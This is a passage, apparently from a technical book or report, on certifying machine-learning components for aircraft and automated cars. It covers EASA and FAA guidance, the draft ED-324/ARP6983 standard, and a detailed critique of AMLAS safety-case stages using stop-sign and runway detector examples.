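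EASA acknowledges that there are not yet suitable ways to meet some challenging objectives at the highest levels of criticality. Its research project on machine learning approval, MLEAP, investigated generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

### From the trained model to the aircraft

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then simplify it for the aircraft, for instance by rounding its weights. Under objective LM-06, they document every such change and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. For the runway detector, they would run the same images through both versions and compare the results separately for each range of visibility. Rounding could easily make the network miss the faint edges it relies on in haze without changing its results in clear weather.

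The team then checks speed and memory use on the aircraft's hardware, as it would for any software. If the team later changes the processor, it has to analyse which objectives the change affects, because the earlier approval does not automatically apply to the new processor.

The independent check of data and learning comes late in the process but covers its earliest steps. A reviewer might find that all the hazy approaches in the data came from one airport with unusually bright runway lights. The network could have passed every test and still depend on those lights. The team would then have to collect more data and probably train and test the network again.

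### EASA's limits and the rule proposal

EASA classifies applications by how much authority they have and how severe a failure would be. At AI Level 1, the system assists a person who takes every decision and action. At Level 2, it can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or not at all. The AI levels are separate from the design assurance levels (DALs). The runway display is AI Level 1 and DAL C, while a system that steered the aircraft under the pilot's supervision would be AI Level 2 and would probably have a higher DAL.

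EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers AI Levels 1 and 2. At first, EASA will not accept supervised-learning components that contain items at DAL A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will initially accept no items above DAL D. EASA also does not allow developers to lower the assurance level of items inside an ML component, but it expects to revisit this limit as experience grows.

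Bezzecchi and colleagues take this last limit to mean that a network gets no reduction for being part of a larger system. On that reading, the Level C version of the runway sign classifier would not qualify, because it combined two Level D networks with a monitor. The reading seems cautious, but the classifier's developers had not shown that the two networks fail independently.

A concept paper is not binding. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with a three-month consultation period according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second notice, due in 2026, was to apply this general framework to the rules for particular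 fields of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities in September lists the first notice among its recent AI work, but not the second.

In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and AI Level 3. EASA accepted comments until 12 August and describes this as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap (EASA, 2026).

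### ED-324/ARP6983

The joint working group that EUROCAE and SAE International set up in 2019 is writing a standard numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard could do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software, if both EASA and the FAA recognise it.

The slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) describe the seventh draft of the standard, which covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground-based air traffic systems. The first issue is limited to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and to DAL C and below. Developers still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment gives a higher level. Human factors and information security are outside its scope. For ground systems, the draft covers SWAL 2 and AL 3, which are levels on two different assurance scales.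 EASA's concept paper excludes both levels for now, so a supplier of air traffic software could follow the standard and still fall outside what EASA initially accepts.

The standard adds a layer, the *machine learning constituent*, between the system and its software and hardware items. ARP4754B still governs the aircraft's systems, DO-178C the software items, and DO-254 the hardware items. A constituent consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. In the runway system, it could be the network, the program that crops each image before it reaches the network, and the program that turns the network's output into a position. A constituent can contain several items or be part of one, and developers treat it as a single entity for assurance.

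Developers first define the constituent's requirements and logical architecture. For the runway detector, one requirement might limit missed runways in each range of visibility. Developers then set requirements for the data, prepare the data sets, and design and train the model. "Validation" means checking that the requirements and architecture are correct and complete. Confusingly, ML engineers use the same word for comparing models during training. "Verification" covers the data sets, the data processing and the trained model, so an image collection can fail verification much as source code can.

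Before programming starts under DO-178C, the developers have to ensure that the model will keep its performance when they map it onto the actual system or software architecture. DO-178C itself does not change. The trained model's role is thus similar to the one Dmitriev and colleagues gave it, as a finished design from which programmers write code.

Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers must assess the fidelity of the implemented model after integration, because verifying each item separately is not enough. Suppose the cropping program and the network run on different processors. Each could meet its own requirements while a small delay between them gave the network an outdated crop, and the displayed runway would lag behind the real one.

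The slides equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which is somewhat questionable. A runway detector could find 99.9% of runways and meet its threshold, but if all the misses occurred at one airport, it would be dangerous for crews landing there.

The committee's schedule has slipped. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and brought about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited more from August to mid-September. The slides gave a publication target of June 2026, but in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The supporting information and use cases should follow in June 2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard for six months without them.

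### The FAA's position

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024, after a series of technical meetings with industry. The FAA wants to use existing safety processes wherever they are adequate and to start with narrow, low-criticality functions. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation, and will approve only learned AI at first. It holds a system's designers responsible and warns against treating AI as if it were a person.

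When the rules do not cover a question that arises in a project, the FAA and the applicant record an agreed solution in an issue paper. The applicant gets an answer before any general standard exists, but other companies may not learn what evidence the FAA accepted.

In its meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics for which applicants will have to write requirements:

| Characteristic | Application to the runway detector |
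|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the calculated position matches the expected one in the data |
| Behaviour | The output inside the operational design domain ("intended") and outside it ("unintended") |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error on new approaches |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative assessment of how good the calculated position is |
| Sensitivity | How far the position moves when the image changes slightly |
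| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all the permitted conditions |

The definition of unintended behaviour is too narrow. Under this definition, a sign detector that relies on yellow grass is behaving as intended, because it does so inside its operational design domain.

The FAA posted a research report in June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, on work done between September 2021 and September 2024. The project assessed verification and validation methods, implementation frameworks, and two ways to limit the harm from a bad output: run-time assurance, which monitors a system in operation, and contingency management, which plans for when the system can no longer do its task. The report recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on monitoring and on how people work with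 AI. The project assessed techniques, so its findings are not evidence that a particular ML component is safe enough to fly. The project ended before the seventh draft of ED-324 and EASA's rule proposal existed.

### Where the approaches agree and differ

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA as working top-down, starting with standards, and the FAA as working bottom-up, starting with applications. Their comparison is useful partly because companies like their employers, Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, have to satisfy both authorities. All three companies would save money if one approval were valid in both Europe and the United States.

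EASA and the FAA agree that conventional assurance has gaps for machine learning, and both begin with less critical functions and models that do not change in service. EASA and the draft standard focus more on how developers prepare the data and train the model. The FAA is concerned that the standard emphasises the development process over the deployed product.

The FAA has a good reason for this. Training normally starts from random weights, so the same team can follow the same process twice and get two networks that behave differently on unusual inputs. An assessor cannot tell from records of the process which network is better. But the value of a product test depends on its data, so the assessor also needs to know where the test images came from and whether the team had already used them to choose the model. EASA holds that an ML model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and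 learning process behind it. In practice, each agency already asks for some of the other's evidence, since EASA requires checks on the aircraft's hardware and the FAA requires complete data.

EASA wants the ED-324 standard to remain valid for both aircraft and air traffic systems, cover the whole development of a model, and reflect a wide range of industry practice. It also worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its rules. That worry was justified, because EASA published its first proposal while ED-324 was still in draft.

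### Do the new objectives replace low-level requirements and coverage?

Reviewers could compare low-level requirements with both the high-level requirements and the code. Structural coverage could reveal code that no requirement called for. A trained network allows neither check, and the new objectives rely mainly on checks of data and performance instead.

The best case for this replacement comes from Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of DO-178C, in which low-level requirements and structural coverage only add confidence in the main argument. If so, developers can replace both with other evidence that gives as much confidence. For a runway detector, thousands of independent approaches sorted by visibility, sun angle and distance may well be more convincing than a review of its weights. The data objectives can also expose some omissions that structural coverage cannot. Coverage of the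 landing warning's code did not reveal that the speed brakes were missing, but a count of images by condition shows that there are none at dusk, provided that dusk is one of the conditions listed.

The strongest objection, which follows from that last proviso, is that learning assurance has no method as systematic as structural coverage for finding behaviour that a network has picked up by accident. The data objectives start from conditions that somebody thought of and check whether the data include them. Structural coverage works from the finished code back to the requirements, which is how it found the forgotten line that silenced the landing warning.

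Explanation methods come closest. EASA requires models to be explainable enough for developers and authorities to find errors in them. A heat map marks the parts of an image that most influenced an output, so it might show that the sign detector was responding to grass. But an engineer has to choose the images and recognise the pattern, and no measure shows when the search is complete.

The objectives therefore seem a reasonable replacement for the part of DO-178C that checks whether software meets its requirements, but not yet for the part that looks for functions that no requirement calls for. This gap supports the decision to stop at Level C for now. It also raises some doubt about Level C itself, because DO-178C requires both low-level requirements and statement coverage at that level.

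### Excluded kinds of learning and approvals so far

None of the initial guidance covers systems that continue to learn in service. The first issue of ED-324 also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. EUROCAE plans a report by June 2027 on what the standard would need to cover it. NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning but defers reinforcement learning, generative AI, and systems based on written knowledge or a mixture of methods. EASA's proposed third concept paper discusses reinforcement learning, but only as guidance under consultation.

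The clearest step towards an approval concerns Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is only Level D. Collins gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training process and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how to show compliance for such a network under several FAA equipment standards.

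Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that ML algorithms "can be certified under existing processes", but agreeing on how to show compliance is not the same as approving a product. One of the paper's three writers, Cofer, works for Collins. The agreement is still a real change, because Dmitriev and colleagues had reported that no authority recognised a means of compliance for machine learning at any level. As with ACAS Xu, however, the network replaces a known calculation that engineers can test it against.

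In Europe, several manufacturers have applied to EASA. Until the rules are ready, EASA uses special conditions based on its concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper mentions none, although a policy paper need not list individual certification projects.

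## How AMLAS turns a safety requirement into a requirement on a model

EASA's objectives require developers to choose suitable performance measures for a model, but a good score helps only if the measures and limits are the right ones. Developers who follow AMLAS have to justify that choice in writing. They do so in the first two of its six stages:

1. Scoping: decide which safety requirements the ML component has to meet, and in which system and surroundings.
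2. Requirements: translate these into measurable requirements on the model.
3. Data: collect and check the data for training and testing.
4. Learning: train candidate models and select one.
5. Verification: test the selected model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Deployment: install the model in the system, test it there and monitor it.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, and the completed patterns together form the safety case for the component. The team can also return to one stage because of a result in another. If the model fails its tests in fog, for example, the team may have to gather more foggy images or reconsider the requirement.

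*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is a revised account of AMLAS, published in a journal by the six researchers who wrote version 1 in 2021. It applies every stage to one example, a road sign detector in an automated car. The deployment stage has gained an activity, which brings the total from 17 to 18. The argument in the first two stages is the same, but the inputs to stage 2 now include the descriptions of the system and its environment. Version 1 is still worth reading for its notes on common mistakes, many of which the journal version leaves out.

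### The top claim and its assumption

In stage 1, the team works out what the component has to do for the system to be safe. Hawkins and colleagues advise the team to take the rest of the system into account. If a map also shows where the stop signs are, the team can allow the detector to miss more of them. A human driver can also act as a fallback, but people tend to rely too much on automation, so the team should not assume the driver will always notice a missed sign. The requirements at this stage do not mention ML or any measure of its performance.

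The top claim, labelled G1.1, is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". The team replaces the text in curly brackets with the name of its component. Four context elements refer to the documents that describe the environment, the system, the component and the allocated requirements.

G1.1 also depends on an assumption, A1.1, that the system safety process has correctly identified the requirements for the component. The component's safety case contains no evidence for A1.1, because Hawkins and colleagues expect the safety case for the whole system to supply a full argument for it.

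Suppose the safety engineers considered fixed stop signs but forgot the hand-held ones that road workers use. The detector could meet every requirement it was given, and the car might still drive into the roadworks. As with MCAS, the fault would lie in the requirements. A reviewer of the component therefore also needs to see the system's safety case. York has a companion method for producing one, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) describes how SACE's fourth stage passes requirements down from the system to its components.

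Below G1.1, the argument branches as follows:

| Label | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G1.1 | The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements | G2.1 for development, and the stage 6 argument for deployment |
| G2.1 | The model, as developed, satisfies the allocated safety requirements | G2.2 and G2.3 |
| G2.2 | The model satisfies the ML safety requirements | G2.4 and G2.5 |
| G2.3 | The ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones | Validation results from stage 2 |
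| G2.4 | The model satisfies the performance requirements | Verification in stage 5 |
| G2.5 | The model satisfies the robustness requirements | Verification in stage 5 |

A performance requirement sets a minimum score for the model's output, and a robustness requirement states the range of conditions in which the model has to maintain its performance. The team can add other types of requirement, such as interpretability, if they affect safety.

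G2.2 and G2.3 together entail G2.1 if "valid" means that any model that satisfies the ML safety requirements also satisfies the allocated ones. Engineers can check G2.2 by testing the model. G2.3 is about the translation from the allocated requirements to the ML safety requirements, so a model can pass every test in stage 5 even if G2.3 is false.

### From stop signs to a score

In the example, the car must recognise stop signs in time to halt. Paterson and colleagues begin with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of stop signs the car meets in 1,000 miles to get the permitted probability of missing a sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so they then work out how many of those frames need a correct detection. The distance at which detection must begin depends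 on the car's maximum speed and its braking on bad roads.

This analysis leads to three requirements on the detector:

| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where a stop sign is within 80 metres |
| SR2 | Have a probability below 1% in each frame of reporting a stop sign on the planned route where there is none |
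| SR3 | Place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |

Paterson and colleagues give no figures for the acceptable number of misses, the frame rate or the number of frames needed, so readers cannot check where the 95% comes from.

In stage 2, two requirements on the model replace these three. The first, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs. The second, MLR2, is that the model keeps this score over the following conditions:

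| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

To calculate average precision, testers compare the boxes that the detector draws around signs with the true boxes. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, reaches a set minimum. This is commonly 0.5, but MLR1 does not specify a value. The detector also gives each box a confidence score. Testers gradually lower the confidence required to accept a box, and at each step they record the recall (the share of signs found) and the precision (the share of reported signs that are real). Recall rises as they accept more boxes, while precision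 usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision is the average of this score over several classes of object, so for stop signs alone the two are equal.

### Does the score guarantee the safety requirements?

Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision because it combines recall, precision and location accuracy, the subjects of SR1, SR2 and SR3. They do not show that a model that meets MLR1 also meets those requirements. The calculations below, which are not from their paper, show that a model can meet MLR1 without meeting all three.

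A detector that finds 90% of signs and never reports a false one has a precision of 1 until recall reaches 0.9, where its precision-recall curve ends. The area under the curve is 0.90, so the detector meets MLR1. But it misses 10% of the signs in the frames, twice as many as SR1 allows.

A detector can also meet MLR1 while raising too many false alarms. Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames with one stop sign each and 1,000 frames with none. At the car's confidence threshold, the detector finds 960 signs and reports a false sign in 20 of the empty frames. Its precision is 960/980, or 98%, and its average precision, as usually calculated, is at least 0.94. It finds enough signs for SR1, but its false alarm rate of 2% on empty frames is twice the limit in SR2. If every test image contained a stop sign, false alarms on empty roads would not affect average precision.

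SR3 sets a limit in metres, but IoU compares areas in an image. Suppose the car estimates the distance to a sign from its apparent size, and the predicted box has the right centre but is too small. At an IoU of 0.5, the box is 71% of the true width, and the car would place a sign that is 80 metres away at 113 metres. Keeping the error within 1.2 metres would require an IoU of about 0.97. For a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a sign 75 centimetres wide is about 16 pixels across at that distance, so the width of the box would have to be right to within a quarter of a pixel. A car that measures distance with a laser scanner would need far less precision from the box.

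Paterson and colleagues recognise that the team has to calculate distances from the video images. They want the team to show that an IoU that violates the limit on mean average precision also violates SR3. But to show that MLR1 is strict enough, the team has to show the converse, that any violation of SR3 also violates MLR1. Even that may be impossible, because an average over many images can hide a few large errors.

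### Missed frames and missed signs

SR1 also has a problem, because it doesn't limit how the missed frames are spread across signs. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a camera that takes ten frames a second captures each sign about 60 times. Missing 5% of frames could mean missing every sign in three frames out of 60, which is probably harmless, or it could mean finding 19 signs in every frame and never detecting the twentieth, perhaps because ivy covers half of it. In the second case, a car that meets 40 stop signs in 1,000 miles would fail to stop at two of them.

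In SR1, "any stop sign" could mean that the 95% applies to each sign separately, which would rule out the second case. The wording is ambiguous, and MLR1 loses the distinction anyway because it pools all the images.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a similar problem for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment limits the probability of missing a sign during a taxi operation to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Applying such a limit to a network instead of hardware departs from normal practice. The system looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. Pai sets the network's miss rate at no more than 10% per image. The probability of seven or more misses is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

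This result depends on Pai's assumption that the images are independent, but successive frames rarely are. If the network missed one sign in ten in every image of that sign, and never missed the others, its miss rate per image would still be 10%, but the system would miss signs 500 times as often as the limit allows.

Pooling can also hide failures in particular weather, as with the runway detector in haze. Suppose 2% of the test images show heavy fog. A detector that finds no signs in those images, finds 92% of the signs in the rest and raises no false alarms still reaches 0.90. MLR2 rules out this detector only if the team applies the limit to heavy fog separately. The table of conditions has 1,728 combinations, so the team also has to decide which to test separately.

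Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose estimating the failure rate for each situation, such as rain at night, and weighting the results by how often each situation occurs. Each estimate includes its uncertainty, so engineers can see which situations have too little data. This would expose the problem with fog. However, the method assumes a roughly constant failure probability within each situation, so it would not single out the ivy-covered sign unless the developers had defined partly hidden signs as a separate situation.

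### What the justification and validation must supply

In the stage 2 pattern, the missing reasoning goes in a justification, J2.1, which explains how the team developed the ML safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues also want it to identify any allocated requirement that the ML safety requirements do not fully cover. For instance, response time depends partly on the car's computer, so the team cannot verify a limit on it using the model alone.

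For the stop signs, a convincing J2.1 would probably need different ML safety requirements to justify:

- Separate limits on missed signs and false alarms, at the confidence threshold that the car will use.
- A limit on the share of signs that the detector misses in too many frames for the car to stop in time.
- A limit on position error in metres at each range of distances, or a calculation that converts it to IoU.
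- A statement of which conditions have to meet each limit separately.

Hawkins and colleagues warned against relying too much on a single measure, and Paterson and colleagues later repeated that several are usually necessary. Even separate limits on misses and false alarms don't account for differences in severity among errors of the same type. In Version 1's example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30.

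The team then validates the ML safety requirements by checking that they capture the intent of the allocated safety requirements. AMLAS describes two common methods. In a review, domain experts judge whether a component that meets the ML safety requirements would make the system behave safely. In a simulation, the team builds a system that meets those requirements and observes what happens in a set of driving scenarios. A second justification, J2.2, explains why the chosen method is good enough.

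A simulation could easily make MLR1 look adequate when it isn't. If the simulated detector misses 10% of frames at random, the car will almost always detect the sign in time. The team also needs to simulate the worst detector that MLR1 permits, such as one that misses one sign in ten in every frame. The car would drive through those signs, and the team would know before training a model that G2.3 was false.

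The Centre for Assuring Autonomy offers a prototype tool, dated May 2022, that creates the safety case automatically as a team works through the activities. A tool like this can show that J2.1 is still blank, but once it is filled in, someone has to judge whether the reason given is a good one.

### The semantic gap

The problem with the stop-sign score is an example of what Burton, Habli and colleagues call the semantic gap in *Mind the Gaps* (2019). This is the difference between what people intend a system to do, which is partly implicit and ambiguous, and the explicit specification that developers build from. They trace the gap to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. For example, a driver may sensibly cross a solid line to get round an obstacle in the lane, although this breaks a traffic law. Nobody has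 to specify this for human drivers, because they use their judgement.

Developers make judgements about risk explicit in the same way. Hawkins and colleagues point out that society may accept a qualified driver or doctor interpreting a vague standard of acceptable risk case by case. The developers of an ML component, however, have to turn that standard into numbers before the system enters service.

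A sample requirement in version 1 of AMLAS shows how easily intent gets lost. The requirement is to identify the presence of any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". Accuracy normally means the share of all answers that are right. If people appear in only 5% of frames, a detector that never reports anyone has an accuracy of 0.95 and meets the requirement.

The University of York's *The importance of intent* presents it as an advantage of machine learning that developers can use examples of behaviour they cannot describe precisely. Burton and colleagues argue that using examples only moves the difficulty, because developers still have to show that the learned behaviour matches the intent. The examples can also be inconsistent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their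 labels were consistent.

Researchers have proposed several ways to narrow the gap. The most dependable is to restrict what the system does. Burton and colleagues mention limits on weather and routes, additional sensors, and human supervision. A company could run the car only on streets where somebody has checked every stop sign and entered it on a map, which would also deal with signs obscured by ivy. This would make the car less useful, and somebody would have to keep the map up to date.

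Other proposals try to make more of the intent explicit. With partial specification, developers write down the properties they can state and accept that the description is incomplete. For a pedestrian, these could include a wireframe of how a body moves. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also describe a proposal to use human perception as the standard, so that a model must recognise any distorted object that a human driver can still recognise. Developers then don't have to define a stop sign, but they need experiments to find out what drivers can see, and drivers sometimes miss signs too.

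Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour satisfaction arguments, which explain why meeting a lower-level requirement is enough to meet the one above it. J2.1 has a similar purpose. Writing a satisfaction argument for MLR1 would have meant explaining how a score of 0.90 ensures detection in 95% of frames, but a one-line calculation gives a counterexample.

Their survey, co-written by one of AMLAS's developers, found that AMLAS provides no detailed method for writing ML safety requirements and no criteria for assessing them. Paterson and colleagues also list how to define precise metrics for these requirements among the open questions.

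## How AMLAS argues from data, training, verification and deployment

A team that has written MLR1 and MLR2 does not yet have a detector. The argument pattern for each of the four remaining stages has one main claim, which Paterson and colleagues break down as follows:

| Stage | Main claim | Claims beneath it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Data | G3.1: the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient | The data requirements are sufficient; the data meet them | Justification report, validation results |
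| 4. Learning | G4.1: the development of the model is sufficient | The model meets the ML safety requirements on internal test data; the type of model, its parameters and the process are appropriate | Internal test results, development log |
| 5. Verification | G5.1: the model satisfies a given ML safety requirement | Verification is independent of development; tests, formal proofs or both show that the model satisfies the requirement | Test results, proofs, justification of the test data |
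| 6. Deployment | G6.1: the component, once deployed, satisfies its allocated safety requirements | Differences in the platform do no harm; integration tests pass; the team manages broken assumptions in service | Assumptions log, platform report, integration test results |

### Data as part of the specification

In the landing warning, low-level requirement L1 told the programmer to compare the altimeter value with 4,000. Nobody writes a rule like this for recognising a stop sign. The network learns what to treat as a sign from labelled images, so those images serve as part of its specification. If the labellers skip every sign half covered by ivy, they have in effect specified that such signs are background.

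In AMLAS, the team writes requirements about the data rather than treating the images themselves as requirements. It then argues that these requirements are sufficient and that the data meet them. Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model, so to establish sufficiency the team only has to show that the data make it possible to develop one.

The data requirements have to address four criteria. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues give these examples:

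| Criterion | What it concerns | Requirement | The team's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the data match the system and its surroundings | DR1: the images represent those from the car's camera. DR2: all signs are found on UK roads | The camera differs, but has the same resolution and similar performance. The images come from Germany, so the team removes those with irrelevant signs |
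| Accuracy | Errors in collecting, processing and labelling | DR3: each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Train the labellers and check a random sample of boxes |
| Balance | The number of examples of each kind | DR4: equal numbers of every road sign in the Highway Code | Merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and use fewer speed limit signs |
| Completeness | Coverage of the conditions in MLR2 | DR5: images of every viable combination of conditions | Add synthetic images of heavy rain |

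Some of these responses are weak. German images still differ from British ones after irrelevant signs are removed. Germans drive on the right, so most signs stand on the other side of the picture, and the detector could learn to expect them there. Relevance can also be a problem in published data sets. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked 12,212 synthetic runway images against the range of approach positions and angles for a landing system. Only about 64% were within that range, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

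DR3 sets no upper limit on the size of a box, so a label twice as wide as the sign complies. If the car estimates distance from apparent size, a detector trained on such labels would place signs at half their true distance. Version 1 of AMLAS avoids this in its pedestrian example by requiring that no predicted box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the person. Label quality can also greatly affect a model's accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

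A data set with equal numbers of each sign can still be unbalanced in other respects. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. It is also unclear why a detector needs equal numbers of every sign to find stop signs safely. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify data criteria from a safety perspective as an open question.

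### Completeness and the 1,728 combinations

The 1,728 combinations of conditions in MLR2 come from three features with four values each and three features with three values each (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). DR5 requires only the "viable" ones. If the team decides that glare cannot occur in heavy fog, 324 combinations drop out and 1,404 remain. Somebody has to justify each exclusion, and this one is doubtful because oncoming headlights can cause glare in fog.

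The number of combinations rises quickly with more features. An example in version 1 has 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. If the stop-sign team needed every combination for each of 43 signs, its 1,728 combinations would become 74,304.

One image of each combination would not be enough. To support a miss rate of 5% within each combination, the 3/n bound requires about 60 independent signs without a miss, or roughly 104,000 for all 1,728. Even that many would leave gaps, because the list of conditions omits snow and distance. SR1 applies up to 80 metres, but a team could fill every combination with signs 20 metres away and have no images of the small, distant signs that the car most needs to detect early.

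Each value on the list also covers many cases. A "severely" damaged sign might be bent double or faded almost to white. An object that hides half of the sign might cover the left half or the half with the letters.

Hawkins and colleagues do not expect complete data for most practical systems. They want the team to look for gaps systematically and explain why the remaining ones are acceptable. For the stop signs, the team would add distance to the list and explain, for example, why the car will not drive in snow.

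Synthetic images can fill some gaps, but the safety case then depends on the program that makes them. Version 1 requires the team to identify how simulated conditions differ from real ones and to show that the differences do not matter. The team may also need images of simulated rain for its final tests. If the same program makes both the training and test images, the tests cannot reveal that the simulated rain looks unrealistic.

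### Three separate data sets

The team produces three data sets. Developers use the *development data* to train and compare models, and the *internal test data* to check promising candidates. The *verification data* are for an independent test of the model the developers release.

The developers must not see the verification data or learn details about them. If they learned that the detector missed a particular sign at dusk, they could add that image to the training data. The next version would then probably find that sign without getting better at finding signs at dusk in general.

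Dario and colleagues put all images of the same runway in one set, because they are so similar that a random split would leak information between sets. Likewise, all frames of one stop sign need to be in the same set, including those from different days.

### Training and the development log

In stage 4, developers train many candidate models and record their decisions in a development log. The log for the stop-sign detector would contain entries such as these:

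- The team chose YOLO because other developers had used it successfully for automated driving.
- Training started from the weights of a detector for an automated truck, which saves time because many features of the two driving scenes are similar.
- The team blended pairs of training images and varied the learning rate during training, and recorded the improvement from each technique.

The log is meant to show that the developers had reasons for their choices and that none of those choices made the safety requirements harder to meet. It also helps developers investigate failed tests. When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer can usually find the faulty line, but a network has no such line. The log at least shows what the developers changed and when.

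If several candidates pass the internal tests, Paterson and colleagues would plot missed signs against false alarms and choose a *Pareto-optimal* model, one that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Suppose model A misses 3% of signs and raises false alarms in 0.5% of frames, while model B misses 1% and raises false alarms in 0.9%. Both are within the limits of SR1 and SR2, and neither is better on both measures. The choice depends on whether driving past a stop sign or braking on an empty road is more dangerous for this car, which safety engineers can judge better than ML developers.

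The log gives little evidence of how well the finished detector works, so AMLAS keeps the arguments about data and training out of the main line of support for G2.2, the claim that the model satisfies the ML safety requirements. Those arguments connect to the main argument through *assurance claim points*, which mark where it needs further grounds for confidence. The diagram shows these points as small black squares, one linking the model named in G2.2 to the argument about training and another linking the data to the argument about data.

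Holloway and Graydon made a similar separation when they put planning and configuration management in DO-178C's confidence argument. If two detectors get the same test results, a reviewer has more reason to trust the results of the one with a good log, for instance because the log shows that the developers took steps against overfitting. But if that detector fails in fog, the log cannot make up for the failure.

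The argument about data has a more direct effect when it concerns the verification set. If a labeller overlooks a sign and the detector also misses it, the test counts the detector's answer as correct.

### Independent tests and difficult images

In stage 5, people other than the developers check each ML safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues want these checks to be more independent the more critical the model is. Separate data may be enough for a less critical model, while a more critical one may need testers from another team or organisation. A verification log records how the testers kept their data from the developers.

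The testers look for images on which the detector is likely to fail. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues suggest conditions at the extremes of the permitted ranges, and also combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. If the testers have no real image of a condition, they alter an existing image. Unlike development data, verification data do not have to be balanced or complete.

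Testing on difficult images helps find failures but gives a poor estimate of how often they will happen on the road. Suppose a detector misses 1% of ordinary signs and 30% of partly hidden signs in fog. If these difficult signs make up half of the test set, the detector misses 15.5% of all test signs. If they make up 1% of signs on the road, it misses about 1.3% there. MLR1 requires a score of at least 0.90 but does not specify the mix of images, so the same detector could pass or fail depending on which images the testers chose.

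The testers could solve this by using two test sets, a representative one to estimate the miss rate and a difficult one to look for failures. The AMLAS pattern allows both, because it includes a claim that the test data are sufficient to verify the *intent* of the requirement. It also includes a claim that the test platform represents the one in the car well enough.

### DeepCert and the fog example

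Fog is particularly difficult for the car's sensors, and Paterson and colleagues want to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent driver. They propose using DeepCert, a tool that adds haze to images and checks whether a network still gives the right answer. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, replace each pixel value *x* with

(1 − ε)x + εC

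where C is the colour of the haze and ε is its level. At 0 the image is unchanged, and at 1 it is a solid block of colour. To find a level at which the network fails, the tool first tries 0.5. If the network passes, the tool tries 0.75, and otherwise 0.25. It keeps halving the interval until the width is below 0.002, which takes nine steps.

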